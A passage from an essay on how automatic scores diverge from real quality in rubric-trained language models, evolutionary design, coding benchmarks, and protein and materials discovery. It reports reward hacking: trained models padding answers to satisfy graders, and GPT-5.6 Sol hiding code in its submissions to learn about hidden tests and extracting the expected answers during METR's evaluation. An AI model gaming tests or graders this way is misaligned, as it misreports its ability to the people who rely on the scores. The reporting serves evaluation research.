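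The largest gains came from rubrics that language models wrote in bulk. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this method for about 110,000 questions. Several models draft items for each question while looking at a sample answer. Another step uses a model to merge the drafts, compare two excellent answers, and add harder items based on what makes those answers exceptional. After training on these rubrics, a model with 14 billion parameters rose from 22.8 to 69.3 on HealthBench, above the 67.2 of OpenAI's far larger GPT-5. Training on the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* produced a score of 47.7 with the original rubrics and 62.1 with rubrics from Li and colleagues.

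These numbers show that the choice of items matters a lot. But HealthBench is itself a rubric, so a model that learns to cover as many likely items as possible will score well whether or not its answers would leave a patient better off.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write fiction by having a frozen copy of the original model compare stories two at a time, at first on a single criterion. They added another criterion every 100 training steps and gave half of the total weight to the newest. In the final check, human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5 percent of the time. When training instead used a fixed rubric and absolute scores, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories' win rate did not consistently improve.

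Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, go further and don't set the items in advance. For each pair of answers, a model lists how they differ, writes items about the differences and compares the answers on each one. An expert drafted the guideline the model follows. A search then tried edits to the guideline and kept those that brought the model's verdicts closer to people's choices on about 2,000 pairs. Jia and colleagues report steady gains from using this system in place of a reward model. The system could in principle detect the turmeric, because the capsules would be a difference between two answers.

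### Scores that rise while answers get worse

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained a model on rubrics from RubricHub and found two ways the score can mislead. The first is that the grader makes mistakes. For items on which the trained model had just begun to earn credit, they compared the grader's verdicts with those of three stronger models. When GPT-4o-mini graded answers to medical questions, the stronger models unanimously rejected 39 percent of these new credits early in training and 65 percent by the end. A typical error was to give credit for an item that asked for two things when the answer contained only one.

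With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Plesner and colleagues found that a cheap grader can be good enough for training, but this result suggests that some are not.

The second problem remained even with the better grader. The three stronger models chose the trained model's answer on 85.8 percent of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

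Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the items reward. About 90 percent of the weight in these rubrics was for including something in the answer, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9 percent was for items that penalised faults or required the grader to check that a claim was true. A rubric writer can easily list what an answer about warfarin should mention, but not every false or distracting thing it might add. The trained model wrote much longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong.

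The judges who saw no rubric were also language models, so this doesn't prove that doctors would prefer the untrained model. But language-model graders' bias towards longer answers can't explain the result, because here they chose the shorter ones. A bigger problem for rubrics is that the trained model's HealthBench score, which is based on items written by physicians, rose throughout the same run while the overall judgments got worse.

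Other researchers study such failures by causing them on purpose. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test bed whose grader has known biases. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, models in one experiment learned to exploit six of eight planted biases within 68 to 478 training steps.

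### Rubric dropout

A fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), another Scale AI study, tried to prevent this by leaving out a different random part of each rubric at each step. Within a step, all attempts at a question are scored on the same remaining items, so their scores are comparable.

Suppose one answer beats the average of its group by 6 points because of a single item, while another beats it by 1 point on each of six items. If each item has an even chance of being left out, both answers lead by 3 points on average. But if f is the chance of leaving out an item and d is the answer's lead on that item, the variance of the total lead is

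f(1 − f) · (sum of d² over all items)

The typical variation is therefore 3 points for the first answer and about 1.2 for the second. Training gets a steadier signal from an answer that is better in many ways than from one that relies on a single trick. Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition about why the method works.

They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on RubricHub's rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to questions from other collections, using those collections' own rubrics. The table gives these scores in percent, and the last column is the average over steps 400 to 600.

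| Training | Highest score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about half of the items dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half of the items dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

In medicine, with the full rubric, the score the stronger model gave peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave the same answers kept rising to 72 percent. Answers from late steps were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. In science, every answer from late steps ran to the maximum length.

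Dropout slowed this decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Most results come from a single training run each, and the stronger judge is still a model. The reward during training was about the same with or without dropout, so a developer who watched only that number would have missed both the decline and the improvement from dropout.

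Near-duplicate items weaken the method. If three items cover the same requirement and each has an even chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar items and kept or dropped each group as a whole, which raised the late scores further in both fields.

Concentrating on a few items seems to have the opposite effect. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) shift training towards items the model can currently learn from, while keeping human weights for evaluation. In Yang and colleagues' medical test, a simplified version of this method averaged 27.0 late in training, compared with 28.2 for the ordinary rubric.

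### Items written by experts and by machines

One rubric that Yang and colleagues print is for a question about the typical age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. A good short answer would be "mostly between 1 and 4, with a peak at 2 to 3". On a plain reading, that meets four of the rubric's sixteen items. The rubric requires a brief answer, but it also requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of anatomical factors and the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and two synonyms for the injury must each appear at least twice.

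Machine-written items can be perceptive too. In another of the printed rubrics, for the question about the die, one item requires the explanation to point out that 5 belongs to both excluded groups and counts only once, which a good teacher might also check. The same rubric calls for at least four numbered sections with headings, which would do little to help a student who hadn't noticed the overlap.

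Physicians' rubrics are shorter and more balanced than machine-written ones. HealthBench's hard subset averages about 12 items per question, compared with about 30 for RubricHub's medical questions. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 22.5 percent of the weight in HealthBench goes to avoiding faults or checking truth, compared with 8.6 percent in the machine-written rubrics they trained on. Physicians still put three-quarters of the weight on what an answer should contain.

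Machines write better rubric items when they are given a good answer to work from. *Checking the Checkers* cites a comparison in which models trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, while models trained on rubrics written without them scored 32.0. If experts wrote the reference answers, the rubrics include some of the experts' judgment. A fair comparison of expert-written and machine-written rubrics would use the same questions for both, train a copy of the same model on each, and have doctors compare the results without knowing which rubrics each copy was trained on.

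### What people still decided

In all of these studies, people chose the goal and would still have to decide whether to let patients or students use the result. The studies differ in how much of the rest they automated.

| Work | Who or what wrote the criterion | What graded each output | How the researchers checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physicians | Language model | Physicians' verdicts on items |
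| Gunjal and colleagues | Language model | Language model | Benchmarks |
| Bansal and colleagues | Experts, through about 100 graded examples | Language model and a search formula | Held-back expert grades for the rubric, search results for the model |
| Li and colleagues | Language models, following set principles | Language model, with programs for items such as word count | Benchmarks, including HealthBench |
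| Motwani and colleagues | A list fixed in advance | Copy of the original model | Human readers and benchmarks |
| Jia and colleagues | Language model, under a guideline shaped by experts and human choices | Language model, with programs for exact requirements | Benchmarks and in-house tests |
| Yu and colleagues | Language models | Program where an item has an exact answer, language model elsewhere | Benchmarks |
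| Mahmoud and colleagues | Language models | Language model | Stronger models, with and without the rubric |
| Yang and colleagues | Language models, with items dropped at random | Language model | Stronger model with other rubrics |

Researchers have automated grading more completely than any other stage. In many of these rows, models also write the criteria, but those models learned from people what good answers look like.

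### Comparing answers with equal scores

If a rubric captures everything that makes an answer good, experts should have no shared preference between two answers with the same rubric score. Researchers could collect such pairs, hide the scores and ask several experts to choose the better answer in each. People would first have to check the grader's verdict on each rubric item, so that grading errors aren't mistaken for flaws in the rubric.

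The useful measure is how often two experts make the same choice. The share of choices that go to whichever answer comes first would be near 50 percent in a shuffled set even if the rubric were terrible. If each expert has a probability p of choosing the answer that most experts favour, two experts agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This is 50 percent when p is 0.5 and 68 percent when p is 0.8. Agreement well above 50 percent means the experts see something the rubric omits. Agreement near 50 percent supports the rubric only if the same experts agree on pairs with clearly different scores. Otherwise they may be guessing.

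Many of the pairs should come from a model trained on the rubric, because one that hasn't been trained on it has not been rewarded for answers that satisfy the items but fail the patient. High-scoring pairs are especially informative. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces overoptimisation to rewards that don't distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones.

In the warfarin example, a clear answer and the one that recommends turmeric would both score 1, and presumably nearly all pharmacists would choose the clear one. The researchers could then add an item about unsafe supplements to the rubric, train the model again and collect new pairs. If experts' agreement on the better answer fell to chance after a few rounds, the missing criterion could be written down and simply hadn't been. But if every round produced a new fault that the rubric missed and the experts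 recognised at once, developers would still need the experts.

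## Programs and designs that pass the test and break an unstated requirement

Rubrics grade an answer's text. Engineers can also run or simulate a program or machine part and measure what it does. A bridge design that collapses in a simulation gets no credit for a well-formatted write-up. But the measurements cover only what somebody thought to include, so a search for high scores can find designs that break requirements nobody stated.

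### Creatures that fell over

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' own accounts of surprises from evolutionary search. This method repeatedly alters designs and keeps the better ones, as Holliday did with bus networks.

In 1994 Karl Sims used this method to create simulated creatures out of connected blocks. He hoped they would walk or crawl, and he scored each creature by its average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because falling turns a tall body's potential energy into speed without any need for legs. Some somersaulted to keep going. Sims had not specified that the speed should come from the creature's own effort. He fixed this by giving each creature time to collapse before measuring its speed.

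Another researcher, Krcah, wanted creatures that jumped. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how high their lowest block rose off the ground, and some scores increased almost tenfold. The new creatures had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Judging by the scores, this looked like a great success, and Krcah discovered the toppling only by watching the creatures.

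### Wrong physics and missing requirements

In some cases the simulator is at fault, though a more accurate one would not have helped Sims or Krcah, since real towers fall over too. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for the brakes that stop an aircraft when it lands on a carrier. A good score required low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Some of the evolved programs applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress and gave a perfect score, although the landing would have wrecked the plane.

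Feldt's problem can be solved without relying on anyone's values. An instrument on a real aircraft would measure a nonzero force, and a programmer could correct the calculation.

A lens system in the same collection had the opposite problem. It performed twice as well as the best designs from an earlier study and met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The optics may have been accurate, but the specification didn't require the lenses to fit inside a camera or a telescope.

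Adrian Thompson's experiment shows that an objective can fail even when candidates are tested on real hardware instead of in a simulator. He evolved the wiring of a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations he had a circuit that did this perfectly. But as Lehman and colleagues recount, it worked only at the temperatures in his laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson disabled parts of the chip that had no connection to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse, apparently because those parts had been affecting it electromagnetically. His score did not measure whether the circuit would work on other chips or at other temperatures. Testing each candidate on several chips at several temperatures would have added that requirement but slowed the search.

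### The stiffest bracket

Structural engineers deal with missing requirements routinely in *topology optimisation*, a method for deciding where to put material in a given space. Software divides the space into small cells and chooses a density ρ for each one, from 0 for empty to 1 for solid. The standard problem is to minimise the compliance c, a measure of how much the structure gives way under its loads:

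c = fᵀu, subject to K(ρ)u = f and a fixed volume of material

Here f lists the forces on the structure, u lists how far each loaded point moves, and K describes the structure's stiffness, which depends on where the material is. If a force of 1,000 newtons bends a bracket by 2 millimetres, the compliance is 2 joules. A bracket with the same amount of material that bends only 1 millimetre under that force has a compliance of 1 joule, which is better.

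This calculation can be accurate and still yield a bracket that no factory can make. The formula has no penalty for a sealed hollow that a mould cannot form or for struts too thin to cast, and it does not reserve space for a mechanic's spanner. With a finer grid of cells, the best shape tends to break up into more and thinner struts, because they can use the same material more efficiently.

Engineers therefore add limits, such as a minimum thickness or a region that must stay empty. Each limit rules out some shapes, so the stiffest bracket that remains can never be stiffer than the stiffest one before, and it is often less stiff. Someone who compared only the scores, without knowing about the limits, could therefore reject the better bracket for its worse score and choose one that nobody can build.

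### An antenna and a table

Sometimes the stated requirements are enough. In 2006, NASA's Space Technology 5 mission launched three small satellites carrying an antenna that evolutionary search had designed, shaped like a bent paper clip. The engineers could state what they needed, which was enough signal over a certain range of angles, at the mission's frequencies, from an antenna small enough to fit on the satellite. When the planned orbit changed, they changed the requirements and ran the search again. They also built and measured the antenna before the launch, which would have revealed an error in the simulation.

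The criterion was sufficient because the antenna does one job and nobody has to like it or understand its shape. Spacecraft engineers already knew how to test its other requirements, such as surviving launch vibration.

Furniture has to please people as well as work. When Peter Bentley set out to evolve designs in the 1990s, professional designers told him that computers could not invent even a table, and asked how he would specify a meaningful score. He rewarded designs that had a flat top, stayed upright under a weight and were light enough to carry. The search produced several working tables, including the classic four-legged kind and one with a small, heavy base. One of the designs was built, and the table was still in use almost twenty years later. Bentley's score did not measure how the tables looked, so someone presumably judged that when choosing which one to build.

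### Tests as a score for programs

Software developers write tests to check their programs, and AI developers use such tests as rewards. An early example is GenProg, an evolutionary search that repairs faulty programs and scores each version by how many tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked that the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it has no numbers out of order. One could even formally prove that this program's output is always in order. The unstated requirement was that the output contain the same numbers as the input, which takes one more line of code to test.

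Larger programs have many more requirements of this kind. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, uses real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before the fix, then writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests check whether the patch fixes the problem and leaves the rest of the program working. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 of these problems, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

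### Patches that maintainers would accept

A patch that passes the tests still has to satisfy the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code. METR (March 2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 patches by five models. All but 31 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

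The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years ago, and this time they accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent would become 50 percent. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' patches that passed the tests. The models' test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates.

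Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Better tests could catch these. Others were verbose or didn't follow the project's standards. A program can check some standards, such as indentation, but it is much harder to test whether a patch is longer than it needs to be.

The maintainers' strictness does not seem to fully explain the models' lower scores in review. Maintainers also rejected a third of the patches by people, but they seemed to object mostly to final details, since they rated about 85 percent of those human patches as at least 80 percent of the way to acceptance. When METR counted every patch above that mark as a success, the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

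Despite these results, models may still be able to write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also contain requirements that nobody told the model about. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives examples. In one problem, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", but the description doesn't mention that name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another, the original programmer fixed three faults at once, and the tests check all three, but the description mentions only one.

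A model can still pass such tests if it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only". The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from training data about a later version of the software, and this recall raised its score.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one from Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, people had clarified its problem descriptions and verified its tests. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation.

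| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro (public set) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500 | 731 |
| Problems in the detailed audit | 138 that OpenAI's o3 model often failed | 286 that an automatic filter flagged |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per problem | AI agents and a researcher, and separately five engineers per problem |
| Flawed problems | 82 | 200 by the agents' review, 249 by the engineers' |
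| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16 percent | 27 or 34 percent |

OpenAI's audit doesn't show how many of the remaining 362 problems are flawed, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model repeatedly failed, and faulty tests are one reason for repeated failure. METR found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of the 27 problems it checked.

Some flaws in SWE-Bench Pro are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that one problem's description asked for one space while its hidden test expected two. Other tests were too lenient and let incomplete patches pass. Engineers who reviewed the benchmark named this as the main flaw in 9.4 percent of it, compared with 4.1 percent in the review by AI agents. The engineers may have been too strict, or AI agents may be worse at noticing what a test leaves out than at noticing what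 it wrongly requires.

The top score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If about 30 percent of the problems are broken, a model scoring 80.3 percent must have passed broken problems that make up at least 10 percent of the benchmark. Some of these passes could be due to lenient tests, and others to lucky guesses about hidden requirements. The Decoder also reports that the firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

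In September 2026 Scale Labs announced a second version, which it calls cleaner and harder to game. Scale accepts that benchmarks built from open-source problems have limitations, but sees this as a reason to keep revising them.

### How long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can do

Copying a solution is one form of cheating, and a test score can depend heavily on how evaluators treat cheating. METR (June 2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

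METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When it counted attempts that involved cheating as successes, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the long tasks then had no data. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

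None of the three treatments is obviously correct. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, and somebody has to decide what a task disallows. For example, reading source code is an ordinary part of programming, but it can be cheating if the code contains the answer.

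### Whether the list of omissions shrinks

People can often fix a test by adding each missing requirement once they discover it. GenProg also produced programs that deleted the files holding the correct answers, and programs that met a limit on processor use by sleeping forever. Lehman and colleagues report that in every case the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour.

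Fixing a flawed test can take several attempts. Charles Ofria was studying small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a program mutated, he measured its copying speed in a separate test and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the surviving programs stopped copying when they received them. After Ofria made the inputs random, programs survived by using their faster method only some of the time, which gave them a fair chance of being slow during the test. His second repair, which compared each program's speed with that of its ancestors during normal running, worked.

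A team searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms got a solution with every atom at the same point in space. The physicists changed their model to rule this out. When the next results broke a different physical law, they ended the collaboration.

We can't infer from these stories how often repairs succeed, because Lehman and colleagues chose the most striking of 90 submissions. But the stories suggest that the list of omissions can run out when the task and the search method stay the same. The search helps to find omissions that designs can exploit to score higher, because those designs soon crowd out the others, as Holliday's useless bus routes did. An omission that doesn't affect the score is harder to find. If one patch in a thousand has a security flaw that no test covers, training doesn't reward the flaw, so it may stay rare, and reviewers may not see it for years.

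Developers usually move to harder benchmarks once models do well on the old ones. The conference summary of *SWE-Bench Pro* reports an average solution of 107 lines across 4 files, compared with 12 lines in a single file for typical earlier benchmarks. It also says a professional engineer reviewed every problem and removed ambiguous tests, yet OpenAI still judged about 30 percent of the problems broken. Larger tasks have more requirements that can be left out, so people have to look for omissions again with each new benchmark. Stronger models may also exploit gaps that weaker ones never reached, but they can also help people find them. OpenAI says models now make it practical to inspect tests in much greater depth.

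Jatin Ganhotra argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) that every leaderboard should come with a record of its audits, including the hidden requirements that its tests assume. Developers of later benchmarks could then check their tests against that record instead of compiling a new list from scratch.

Some developers are also trying to test for the qualities that maintainers found lacking. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* gives credit for "tasteful" solutions by combining tests of whether the code works with measures of whether it follows the project's existing practices. This might have caught many of the patches that METR's reviewers rejected for poor style. But existing practice is a proxy for what maintainers want, and these measures would penalize a patch that replaced a practice they hoped to drop. METR expects that maintainers may change their standards as AI agents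 write and review more code. Maintainers will therefore need to say when a test of good style is out of date.

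## What laboratory measurement settles in protein and materials design

An instrument can measure how tightly one protein binds to another, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's standards, unlike the quality of a software patch. If automatic checks can replace human judgment anywhere outside mathematics and computing, they should be able to do so in protein and materials design. They have largely replaced it in predicting the shapes of proteins.

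### How CASP tested AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of a chain cheaply, but finding its shape by experiment is slow. Since 1994, groups have entered programs that predict the shape from the sequence in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest held every two years. As *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains, the organisers send out sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have just found or are about to find, but have not released. The groups have three weeks to return predictions. The organisers pick proteins that are usually harder to predict than a recently solved protein chosen at random.

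The main score compares the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid with its position in the experimental structure:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction with 60, 80, 95 and 100 percent of its atoms within the four distances scores about 84.

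DeepMind's AlphaFold2 came first in the 2020 contest. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* reports that AlphaFold2's standardised score, which measures how far a group is above the average, was two to three times the next group's. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who were members of the assessment team, wrote in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that AlphaFold2's models were often essentially indistinguishable from experimental structures.

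The design of the contest rules out most of the doubts people have about other benchmarks. DeepMind could not have trained on the answers, because nobody had published them. The score depends only on where the atoms are, and rival groups worked on the same proteins at the same time. People chose the four distances, and a stricter version of the score uses 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, but such a large lead is unlikely to depend on that choice.

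Researchers could also correct the experimental structures used to judge the predictions. For three of the proteins, experimenters had data from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which gives information about distances between atoms. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* reports that in two cases AlphaFold2's prediction fitted these data at least as well as the experimenters' own structure did. It fitted worse for the third protein, which changes shape a lot. In one case researchers used the prediction to reanalyse the data and arrived at a better experimental structure. This was possible because both the prediction and the experimental structure could be checked against the same measurements.

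### Designing a protein that binds

Designers now run the problem in reverse and invent proteins that attach to a chosen target. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body, so such *binders* are a common starting point for medicines. A design cycle has five steps:

1. Researchers choose a target and sometimes a particular spot on it. In *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors*, the target was BCMA, a protein that is abundant on the cancer cells of multiple myeloma. For one of their two methods, the researchers picked spots by hand or with a prediction tool.
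2. Software generates candidates. A program called RFdiffusion proposes backbones, and another program fills in the amino acids. BindCraft, as *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* describes, starts from a random sequence and keeps changing it to raise AlphaFold2's confidence that it will attach to the target.
3. Computed scores, such as AlphaFold2's confidence in how the two proteins fit together, filter the candidates. In an earlier version of the myeloma study, the researchers generated 20,000 to 30,000 backbones before filtering.
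4. A laboratory makes the best candidates, often by putting their DNA into cells that then produce the protein.
5. An instrument measures how tightly each one binds.

The usual measure of tightness is the dissociation constant, K_d. Naughton, in *How to Design Antibodies*, defines it as the concentration of free binder at which a target molecule has a 50 percent chance of being bound. At concentration c, the share of target molecules with a binder attached is

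c / (c + K_d)

At a free concentration of 10 nanomolar, a binder with a K_d of 1 nanomolar occupies 91 percent of the target, while one that binds a thousand times more weakly, with a K_d of 1 micromolar, occupies 1 percent.

The third step relies on a proxy, AlphaFold2's confidence, and BindCraft optimises heavily for it. By Goodhart's law, some designs should score well without binding anything. The fifth step catches these designs, so the process is better placed than training on rubrics, where the final check is often another language model.

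### Success rates

Designers have become much better at this within a few years. In the table, the figure for older methods comes from *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* and the one for RFdiffusion from *Extracellular Peptide-Ligand Dimerization Actuator Receptor Design*. BindCraft's developers reported its range. The next two rows come from *BoltzGen*, which introduces another design program, and from Manifold Bio, a company that tested a million designs from NVIDIA's Proteina-Complexa in one experiment. The last row comes from Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026).

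| Method | Designs that bound | Targets with at least one binder |
|---|---|---|
| Older physics-based methods | Generally below 1% or 0.01%, depending on the target | |
| RFdiffusion | Under 20% | |
| BindCraft | 10–100%, depending on the target | |
| BoltzGen | | 66% of 9, with up to 15 designs each |
| Proteina-Complexa | | 68% of 127, with about 7,900 designs each |
| Claude, with open design tools | 22–35% | 14 of 15 |

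The two columns measure different things. If each design binds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n designs binds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p were 10 percent, 15 designs would produce at least one binder 79 percent of the time, and even if p were only 0.1 percent, 7,900 designs would almost always produce one. Yet Manifold Bio found no binder for about a third of its targets. So for some targets, that method or that way of measuring must almost never find a binder, however many designs the laboratory tries. BindCraft's results also vary by target. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* reports that when outside researchers used it to design short peptides, it produced good binders for the cancer protein MDM2 and for one site on the protein WDR5, but none for PD-1/PD-L1, an important target in cancer treatment. The choice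 of targets can therefore change the success rate a great deal.

Anthropic's staff chose 16 targets that the testing laboratory Adaptyv Bio had used in its open competitions, hackathons and benchmark. Claude had a higher hit rate than the contest entrants on most of them, according to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*. Two outside laboratories made every design exactly as Claude delivered it. Anthropic published the failures too, but left out one target that clumped together and gave no usable reading. The results are strong evidence that a language model can run steps two and three by itself, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar targets, because many of the 16 were well studied and Claude may have learned from published work on them. The BoltzGen team, by contrast, deliberately chose targets unlike any protein with a known bound structure.

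Antibody designers now have a blind contest modelled on CASP. Aureka (2026), which won one of its three tasks, reports that 29 organisations took part and that the organisers tested 511 antibodies under identical conditions. Aureka's best antibody had a K_d of 94.7 picomolar, binding about 2,000 times more tightly than the antibody Aureka started from.

The newest program, RFD4-Proteina, appeared in October 2026. UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) reports that its success rate on computed benchmarks is five to ten times that of earlier models. It also mentions successful laboratory tests but gives no rate for them, so the size of the improvement at the fifth step is unclear.

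### From a binder to a medicine

A K_d has no label that tells the researcher whether it is low enough. Naughton notes that designers often count anything below 1 micromolar as a success, though a binder that weak would probably be useless as a drug. Anthropic itself describes designing a tight binder as only the first step for many kinds of medicine. A drug needs several other properties:

| Property | What can measure it |
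|---|---|
| Blocks or activates the target as intended | Tests in cells |
| Leaves other proteins alone | Binding tests, for the proteins someone thinks to include |
| Stays stable, doesn't clump and is practical to manufacture | Laboratory tests |
| Reaches the diseased tissue and lasts long enough | Tests in animals, then patients |
| Doesn't provoke a harmful immune reaction | Laboratory tests in part, but mainly clinical trials |
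| Makes patients better | Clinical trials, once someone has chosen the outcome to measure |
| Does enough good to justify its side effects and cost | Trials and accounts can measure each of these, but not how much of one is worth how much of another |

Most of this list supports the optimists. A laboratory or a trial can measure all but the last property, and people who disagree about a drug can usually agree to wait for the result. But improving one property can harm another. For binders to SARS-CoV-2, *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports a conflict between sticking to the virus and not sticking to other copies of the binder. If designers score only the first, they may get proteins that are sticky in general. The organisers of the antibody contest therefore set criteria for whether an antibody was practical to develop, and Aureka says six of its designs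 met them and had a K_d below 10 nanomolar. People had to decide to include those criteria and how strict to make them.

### What the A-Lab made

In November 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME project predicted 2.2 million inorganic crystal structures and listed almost 400,000 of them as stable. A related paper published that month, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), presented the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley. Its software proposes a recipe based on earlier publications, robots mix and heat the powders, and an X-ray instrument records a pattern of peaks from the product. Programs then work out which compounds would give that pattern. If the target compound makes up less than half of the product, the laboratory tries another recipe. The paper claimed that in 17 days the A-Lab made 41 of the 58 new compounds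 it attempted.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that it had made none. In 35 of the 36 samples that the A-Lab's team had classed as full successes, they found at least one of four errors:

| Error | Samples |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
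| Nothing shows that the atoms are in the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound itself is already known | 3 |

The third error is the most common and the least obvious. In the predicted structure of Mg₃NiO₄, magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate, regular positions. This order should produce a peak at about 21 degrees, which the measured pattern lacks. The pattern instead fits a known material, studied for years, in which the two metals share the same positions at random. The crystal's repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel oxide and 4.203 in the sample. The sample's width is about a quarter of the way from the first value to the second, so about a quarter of its metal atoms are nickel, as predicted. Five other products were probably relatives of Naples Yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

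Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded in *Author Correction* (January 2026). They had reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers had checked the work. After removing one compound that was in the training data by mistake, they confirmed 36 of 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive. (These are not the same 36 samples that Leeman and colleagues counted.) They also said that by "novel", a word since removed from the paper's title, they had meant new to the platform, not necessarily new to science.

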